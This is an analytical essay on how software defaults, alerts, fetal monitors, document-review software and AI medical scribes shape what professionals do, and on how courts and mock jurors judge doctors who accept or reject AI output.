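Prescribing software gives much clearer evidence of how a suggested answer affects professionals, because hospitals can change the suggestion and measure the effect. One kind of suggestion is a default, the option that takes effect unless the user changes it. At Michigan Medicine, researchers asked patients aged 12 to 25 how many opioid doses they had used after having their tonsils out. They then cut the default prescription from 30 doses to 12, which was enough for most of these patients. Surgeons could still enter any number. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by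 45.3 percentage points and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29.2 percent. Patients did not report worse pain control.

The researchers had deliberately not announced the change. For *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) later interviewed 16 of the surgeons, and none had noticed the new default. Several who had written 12-dose prescriptions thought it had not affected them. Professionals who say they judge every AI draft for themselves may be making the same honest mistake.

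Defaults don't always have such a large effect. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx to keep their usual settings or to use a default of ten tablets. Across 21,331 prescriptions, the new default raised the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. Before the change, 38 percent of prescriptions at the sites that received it were already that small, so there was less to change than in Michigan. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* also reports a clear effect only at a site where few prescriptions had followed the guidelines beforehand.

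Removing an option from the screen can have an even larger effect. Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* reports that generic prescribing rose from about 75 percent to over 98 percent when the software stopped showing doctors brand-name versions unless they asked for the full list. The change had lasted when the hospital checked two and a half years later. Clinicians at a hospital in Bristol removed an intravenous starch fluid from one prescribing template to reduce its use. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) reports that average use fell from 480 to 21 millilitres per patient, although doctors could still order the fluid elsewhere in the same system. The study had no control group, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

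Hospitals also use alerts that interrupt a doctor's order to warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors override most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 percent. Reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of these overrides appropriate, so a high override rate may show only that the alerts are poor. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, which leads doctors to dismiss correct warnings too.

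Alerts fail and defaults succeed because busy doctors usually take the quickest way to finish an order. Dismissing an alert is quicker than reconsidering the prescription, and accepting the hospital's default is quicker than changing it. Doctors also take defaults as a sign of what is expected. One Michigan trainee said that the number on the screen makes doctors think it is the right amount for the operation, and that "we're very hardwired to believe Epic", the company that supplies the software. Several surgeons became more comfortable with the lower default after learning that it was based on patient data, but it had already changed their prescriptions by then.

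*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a 2023 review of 18 hospital studies, likewise found that changing defaults was the most consistently effective method it covered. All but one of the studies had a moderate or serious risk of bias, so the Bronx trial is a better guide to the size of the effect than the larger before-and-after results.

An AI draft works much like a default several hundred words long, and a message telling the doctor to check it works like an alert that appears every time. If so, a hospital that wants its notes to include a patient's answer about bladder control should put the question in the template before it sends reminders. The Bristol template is the closest comparison for omissions from a draft, because the starch fluid disappeared from the menu without any warning beside the remaining choices.

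### Fetal monitors and the fear of being sued

Electronic fetal monitoring came much closer to being required than any of these tools. The monitor records a baby's heartbeat continuously during labour, whereas in the older method, intermittent auscultation, a midwife or nurse listens at set intervals. *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics*, a fiercely critical history, explains that hospitals adopted the monitors before anyone had tested them in randomized trials. According to *The Ethics of Teaching Physicians Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, 12 trials published between 1976 and 1995 found no benefit over listening at intervals, but more caesarean sections. Hospitals kept buying monitors, and The New Republic's *Most Common Childbirth Practice in U.S. Is Unnecessary & Dangerous* puts their use at 45 percent of pregnant women in the United States in 1980 and 85 percent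 by the time of the article.

The critics slightly overstate their case. *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review in which monitoring halved the risk of seizures in newborns but did not reduce deaths or cerebral palsy. Seizures are rare, so doctors would have to monitor 667 women to prevent one, and 15 more of those women would have a caesarean. Most of the trials are over 20 years old. This evidence is weak support for a device that Dakkak and colleagues describe as the standard of care.

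Lawsuits are part of the explanation. The monitor produces a tracing that a lawyer can show to a jury years later. A National Academies volume cites a 1980s finding that 80 percent of obstetric malpractice claims in Massachusetts included a charge of failing to perform a caesarean. LSU Law Center's *Fetal Monitors* points out that irregularities in a tracing look very important in hindsight if the baby was born with an injury. The critics say that 99 percent of the monitor's alarms are false. If they are right, jurors who see the tracing of an injured baby never see the many similar tracings from babies who were fine.

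A doctor could avoid creating such evidence by not using the monitor. But the doctor would then have no tracing to show that the baby had seemed well and, in a state where custom sets the legal standard of care, would have to explain departing from what most hospitals do. Both risks push doctors towards monitoring, and an abnormal tracing then pushes them towards a caesarean. The National Academies volume calls the evidence that fear of lawsuits leads to caesareans plentiful but anecdotal, with no data on how many caesareans are purely defensive.

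Convenience probably mattered too. In WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, the *New York Times* reporter Sarah Kliff says that hospitals keep the monitors for business and efficiency reasons as well as from fear of lawsuits. Listening at intervals requires someone to come to the bedside and observe the woman closely each time, and the LSU page describes how routine monitoring changed that pattern of care. A hospital that had reduced its staff because of monitoring would need more midwives or nurses if it went back to listening at intervals.

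Guidelines alone have not reversed the routine use of continuous fetal monitoring. British guidance recommends listening to the fetal heart at intervals for healthy women with uncomplicated pregnancies. MacLellan, Ade and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and barriers to the practice of intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring*, spent 313 hours observing 11 maternity units in England and Wales, and found intermittent listening largely absent from obstetrician-led wards. Staff there treated continuous monitoring as the default. They had to reassess whether a woman could safely stay on intermittent listening, but did not ask whether a woman on a monitor still needed it. Training and job descriptions for monitoring specialists barely mentioned intermittent listening, which one midwife called a "lost art". It remained in use in midwife-led units, especially where senior staff supported it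 and experienced midwives taught others.

English law makes this result more surprising. Under *Bolam*, a midwife who competently followed national guidance would have a strong defence, but MacLellan and colleagues describe a defensive climate that critical media coverage and public inquiries had helped create. Professionals may respond more to the prospect of blame than to the test a court would apply. *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues, 2025) also treats the monitor as a case in which good evidence was not enough.

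AI scribes could become expected in a similar way. Suppose most clinics keep a detailed AI-drafted note of every visit. A doctor who writes short notes by hand might worry about how they would look in court, and buy an AI scribe for protection. Nearly all doctors could then come to use AI scribes without any trial showing that patients benefit, and a jury might later take the scribes' popularity as proof that careful doctors use them.

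### Software that courts allowed but did not require

Software for reviewing documents in litigation had better evidence behind it than fetal monitors, but courts left it optional. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for relevant ones to hand over. With technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses these examples to rank the rest. The lawyers can check a random sample of the documents it rejected. If the software rejects 2.5 million documents and 12 of the 2,400 sampled are relevant, it has missed roughly 12,500.

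In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails, the New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved predictive coding, the use of software to identify relevant documents, for appropriate cases. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck treated it as settled law that parties may use the method to search their own documents. An English court also approved it in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where about three million documents remained after duplicates were removed. Both sides had agreed to use the software, and the judge saw no evidence that it was less accurate than human reviewers.

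In *Hyles v. New York City*, also from 2016, an employee suing for discrimination asked Peck to make the city use the software instead of keyword searches. Peck had long supported the method and thought it would generally work better. But the city could choose its own method as long as the search was reasonable, and the law did not require the best tool. Peck accepted that refusing to use the software might one day be unreasonable, but wrote that "we are not there yet".

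The software was permitted but not required. *Hyles* does not settle whether a lawyer could be negligent for ignoring it, because the complaint came from an opponent, not from a client who had paid for weeks of unnecessary reading. Ten years after *Pyrrho*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave the example of a solicitor who fails to suggest such a tool to a client.

The monitor thus became expected even though it was less well tested than the software, which stayed optional. One reason is probably that litigants could ask a judge whether they were allowed or required to use the software before anyone had lost a case over it. Obstetricians had to guess what a jury would think after a baby had been injured, and using the monitor must have seemed safer. Doctors deciding whether to use an AI scribe are in the same position as the obstetricians. So are most lawyers who draft with AI, although judges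 have told them in advance that they must check their citations.

### How AI drafts differ from earlier tools

Like a copied note or a default prescription, an AI draft is easiest to leave mostly unchanged. But copied text is relatively easy to trace. Steinkamp and colleagues could find it by looking for ten identical words, whereas an AI scribe can reword an outdated diagnosis at every visit. By their measure, the notes would seem to contain more new information even if they were no more accurate. Hospitals that switch to AI scribes could therefore report less duplication while their notes still repeat outdated information.

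New wording has a different drawback in contracts, which is that no court has interpreted that exact sentence. A copied clause may have a hidden defect, as the *pari passu* clause did, but lawyers can look up how courts have read it. A drafting tool might paraphrase the clause or reproduce it along with its defect. A lawyer needs to know which has happened, and that is hard to tell from a smoothly written draft.

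AI models also change far more often than earlier tools did. The trials of fetal monitoring took about two decades, and the basic method stayed the same throughout. By the time a two-year trial of an AI scribe ends, there might be no clinic still using the version tested. Frequent updates could slow the drift in standards if each version removes old faults before people get used to them. But a doctor who has stopped reading drafts closely probably won't start again just because the vendor has released a new model.

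A vendor can correct an AI drafting tool centrally, which is its most useful difference from copied contracts. Clarifying the *pari passu* clause would have required action by many firms, each with its own precedents and clients. But a central change can also make every draft worse. None of the 16 Michigan surgeons noticed an improvement in their default, so they might not have noticed a mistake in it either.

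A hospital could guard against this by keeping recordings of a few hundred consultations, with the patients' consent, and running each new version of the scribe on them before doctors use it. Staff could then compare what the old and new drafts leave out. A law firm could do the same with the files of closed cases.

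## How courts and juries would judge the new habits

Courts have said very little about whether a professional is negligent for signing a faulty AI draft. The sanctions for invented citations don't settle the question, because judges can impose them without asking what other lawyers do. The best available evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public read about a malpractice case and judge the doctor as jurors would. The main experiments concern treatment advice and diagnosis, so applying their results to drafting takes some care.

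### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

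In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023. The table gives average ratings from the participants who passed the researchers' checks, 1,356 in the first experiment and 1,202 in the second.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
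| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the dose matched the AI's advice, whether or not it was the standard dose. They rated a doctor 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose. Participants cared more about whether the doctor followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. By 2023 the two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the comparison is rough because the researchers also excluded a larger share of participants in 2023.

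Doctors reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice when it is standard, but rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose doesn't reduce that risk. The experiments cover only decisions that ended badly, so the AI turned out to be right whenever the doctor rejected its advice. Real lawsuits are similar in that patients don't sue over disagreements that helped them.

In Germany, court-appointed experts have more influence than in the United States, and no lay jury decides the case. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore gave the same story to 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient than the American public, but they still rated doctors more highly for accepting the AI's advice than for rejecting it. They rated the two kinds of acceptance about equally, at roughly 6 out of 7. Doctors who agree with the AI would probably still have an advantage if other doctors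 judged them.

### Radiologists who missed a bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 participants to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some participants read nothing about AI. The others learned that the radiologist had used an AI system, which had either missed the problem too or found it.

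In the brain case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but a correct AI result hurt the defence much more than an incorrect one helped it.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that without this information, people assume that AI "gets everything perfect".

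A follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist had worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either only after seeing the AI's result or both before and after. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (about 53 percent) when the radiologist had read it twice.

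With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points. Even so, the difference could matter a great deal in court. If 12 jurors chosen at random went with their majority, they would find against the radiologist about 95 percent of the time after one reading and 47 percent after two. Real jurors deliberate, and many courts require more than a bare majority, so these figures are only a rough guide.

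The 53 percent is also close to the 56 percent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so a second reading may cancel most of the penalty for disagreeing with an AI system that was right. The study can't show which part of the routine helped, because the radiologist who read the scan twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result.

Together, the experiments suggest that jurors consider how a doctor reached a decision as well as the harm it caused, and that they judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with AI that was right. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, warns that this gives radiologists a reason to defer to the software, and that patients undergo extra tests as a result.

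### From scans and doses to drafts

Participants in the chemotherapy experiments were fairly lenient toward doctors who accepted wrong output from an AI system, and a doctor who signs a faulty draft has done the same thing. But jurors may be less forgiving when a doctor signs an ambient scribe's note that leaves something out. A doctor may reasonably think that a dosing system has found something in the data that a person would miss, whereas a scribe works from a conversation that the doctor took part in.

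The closest match to an omission in the radiology experiments is the version in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, since nothing on the screen prompted a second look. In that version, the AI made little difference to the radiologist's chances of being found liable. A second reading might not help either, because its effect is unknown when the AI fails to detect the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

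A doctor could jot down the main findings before opening an AI-drafted clinical note, much as a radiologist might read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Jurors might give the doctor credit for that, though the experiments didn't test it. Even if they didn't, the habit would be worth having if it helped doctors catch more omissions.

Error rates made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist, but in a drafting case they could also show that a doctor had ignored a known risk. A doctor who knows that a scribe leaves something out of 18 percent of its drafts, the rate in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, would have to explain why they didn't check for omissions.

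*Is Consent-GPT valid?* is closer to drafting because it concerns what a patient is told. Its 376 participants judged whether a patient would be justified in suing a hospital over surgical complications. A surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI system had obtained the patient's consent, either with or without mentioning the complications. Support for suing was low when the complications had been mentioned, with a median of 20 out of 100 for the AI and 10 for each of the doctors, and substantially higher when they had not, whoever had obtained the consent. Jurors may likewise care more about what a note leaves out than about who or what drafted it.

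Jurors inclined to blame the software may end up blaming the doctor who used it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping or a dangerous weight-loss plan. About 36 percent assigned some of it to the AI. When told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, participants moved that blame to the person using the AI or to the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

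In a dispute over a clinical note, the doctor is the user and the patient is the victim. Under the American rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is partly at fault recovers nothing, so a patient assigned even a small share of the blame could lose all compensation.

### An omission that most colleagues would have signed

Suppose a patient sees a family doctor about a painful knee and mentions having lost weight without trying. The doctor means to come back to the remark but forgets. The AI scribe leaves it out of the draft note, which the doctor reads once and signs. Two months later a colleague sees the patient, finds nothing about weight in the note and doesn't ask. The patient turns out to have cancer, which the delay has made harder to treat.

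Failing to follow up the remark during the visit may be negligent whether or not the doctor used a scribe. It is harder to say whether signing the note was negligent. Suppose the defence shows 100 family doctors a video of the consultation and gives them the same draft, and 65 sign it without adding the weight loss. That is close to the rate at which the physicians in Biro's experiment missed errors.

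Under a strict custom test, the defence could cite the 65 doctors out of 100, but the patient's lawyer could reply that the figure shows a common mistake, whereas a custom is something doctors do on purpose. Few doctors would say they make a practice of leaving out unexplained weight loss. The defence would do better to prove that most doctors read a draft once and rely on their memory of the visit, and that this doctor did the same. If the experts agreed, the doctor should win, even if he or she could have opened a transcript with one click.

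Under *Bolam*, the defence needs expert witnesses who consider a single reading from memory a sound method, perhaps because replaying every consultation would take hours away from other patients. An expert who says only "I would have missed it too" does not meet that requirement. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could still reject the witnesses' view as illogical, since unexplained weight loss is a well-known warning sign and searching a transcript might take only a minute. But judges rarely do this, so a doctor with good witnesses would probably win, even if only a small minority of colleagues worked the same way.

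The test in Section 5 of the 2024 Restatement depends on what peers regard as competent, so the same 100 doctors could also say whether a competent note would include the weight loss. If 85 say yes, at least 50 of those 85 must have signed the draft without it. A jury could therefore find the doctor negligent for doing what most of the profession would have done. The defence would argue that this was a mistake of the kind competent doctors sometimes make. The jury would then have to decide whether the doctor had read the draft carefully enough, which this test leaves more open than the other two do.

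American jurors may not distinguish the custom test from the newer one. Tobia and colleagues also asked participants whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and their answers followed the same pattern as their ratings of reasonableness. The participants had no expert evidence about what most physicians do, so they may have assumed that sensible decisions were also common. Expert witnesses might correct that assumption. If they don't, the wording of the legal test will matter less before an American jury than before an English judge, who has to give reasons.

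Hindsight would make the defence harder under any test. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin as saying that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, "it is not easy to convince them" to excuse a radiologist who missed it. A remark about weight may seem just as obvious when a lawyer reads it out on its own, though the doctor heard it among dozens of others. The defence could show jurors the video and the draft, and ask them to find the gap before anyone points it out.

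### When the note itself is evidence

The clinical note is often the main evidence of what happened at a visit. A court has good reason to trust a note from the same day over a patient's memory years later, but that reason is weaker if software wrote the note and the doctor barely read it.

*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes "hallucinated compliance", in which a note includes a standard section about things nobody discussed or did. For example, a note might say that the doctor explained the risks of an operation when the doctor never mentioned them, giving the doctor a false defence against a patient who says so. A wrong note can also harm the doctor's case. In slides published by the National Academies, a clinician recalls a clear decision to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".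 If the clinician had signed that note and the patient had kept taking the drug, the record would have contradicted the clinician's account of the visit.

A recording could settle either dispute. Physicians Practice (2026) explains that each visit with a scribe produces audio, an interim transcript, a draft and metadata, all of which the vendor holds. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows what the doctor changed, and the metadata may show when the doctor opened the draft and when they signed it. A doctor who signed a 700-word note nine seconds after opening it could hardly claim to have read it, since reading it would normally take about three minutes. A longer interval would not prove that the doctor read the note, because they may have been on the phone.

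Malpractice insurers worry about this evidence. In *Always On*, Byrne (2025) advises doctors on behalf of the insurer ProAssurance. He warns that if a system keeps the full audio, it will "undoubtedly be discoverable", meaning that the patient's lawyers can obtain it. Even a minor mismatch between the audio and the note could suggest that the doctor did not review the draft properly. Byrne therefore sees little reason to keep the audio once the note is final. He recommends that practices set a clear deletion policy and follow it consistently, so that nobody can accuse them of destroying evidence.

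Many organisations already delete recordings quickly. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days and Microsoft for up to 90, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing* says a leading vendor keeps them for a year and no particular regulation sets the period. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says hospitals delete transcripts as soon as the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice claims.

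The draft and any edits the doctor made may stay in the patient's record after the recording is deleted. If the doctor made no edits, a court could see that but could not tell whether the draft needed any.

Patients may be unable to get a recording even while it exists. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient in Washington State asked for the recording of a telehealth visit in which the doctor withdrew from the patient's care. Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a trial judge ruled against the patient on 7 August 2026. The judge held that the state's health records law gave the patient no right to the recording because it served an "administrative purpose", which was to help the doctor write the note.

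The ruling concerned that right of access, and a patient who sues for malpractice may have other ways to obtain a recording. The American Medical Association, which supported the clinic, thinks recordings should be protected in lawsuits too. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that the rules on transcripts vary by jurisdiction. The insurer MICA notes that a practice may also have to stop deleting material during a lawsuit, but that does not help if the recording was already deleted after 14 days.

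Insurers can benefit from the deletion of recordings even if most doctors keep accurate notes. Suppose 100 lawsuits depend on what the doctor said, and the recordings would support the doctor in 80. A court that trusts signed notes would probably have believed most of those 80 doctors anyway. The recordings would mainly change the results of the other 20, in the patients' favour. But a doctor who checks drafts carefully has a reason to keep proof of the checking, since jurors can give credit for it only if they know it happened.

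Misrai and colleagues suggest a compromise in which hospitals keep the audio only until the clinician has confirmed the transcript, or for a short period of quality checks, and then use transcripts without patients' names for audits. They also warn that doctors who fear later scrutiny may start to speak for the record instead of to the patient.

### What doctors say about their own liability

Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs. The physicians expected to be responsible for any harm. The paper's title quotes one of them on prescribing, and another said that "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's". In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians disagreed about whether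 a flawed recommendation would make the doctor, the institution or the developer liable.

The physicians in Mansi and colleagues' study were unsure which of their actions could become evidence. American doctors already have to click to confirm that they have seen the most serious drug warnings, and the software records the click. The physicians did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would count in the same way. One wanted to correct the tool but worried about ticking the feedback box in case there was later "a bad outcome and a suit". Another would email the medical director about an error instead of reporting it through the tool, to avoid becoming responsible for catching its mistakes.

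The researchers recruited these physicians through their own contacts and referrals, and the tool in the study did not draft notes. But if doctors who use AI scribes have similar fears, vendors may never hear about many of the omissions those doctors notice, and so may not correct them.

Almost all the physicians said they protect themselves in difficult cases by consulting a trusted colleague and recording the advice. That is sensible for an unusual prescription but impractical for 20 routine notes a day. For those notes, a doctor's best protection may be a checking routine they can describe in court and show they followed.

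### Why there are so few decided cases

Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that no public malpractice case had been tied to an AI scribe. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the publication that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such lawsuits take a long time. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. These claims concern AI in patient care generally.

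Lawsuits over earlier medical technologies took years to appear. In Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, the first suits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT scanning and four years after MRI. AI scribes have been in wide use for only a few years, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that they are safe.

Most malpractice claims settle, which usually keeps the facts out of the public record. If a recording shows that a patient reported a penicillin allergy and the doctor signed a note that omitted it, the insurer has a strong reason to settle. Trials are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, as they might over the forgotten weight loss. Judges will therefore develop the law on drafted notes from unusual cases, while insurers will see far more of the ordinary ones.

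The mock-juror experiments may influence doctors before any such judgment does. Tobia and colleagues note that the likely verdict affects what the parties settle for, and Tacconelli and colleagues add that fear of liability reaches doctors through hospital policies and insurers' advice. *Using AI medical scribes*, by the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, already discourages automatic signatures on AI-generated text. If insurers made this advice a condition of cover, they could change how doctors sign notes years before a court ruled on the question.
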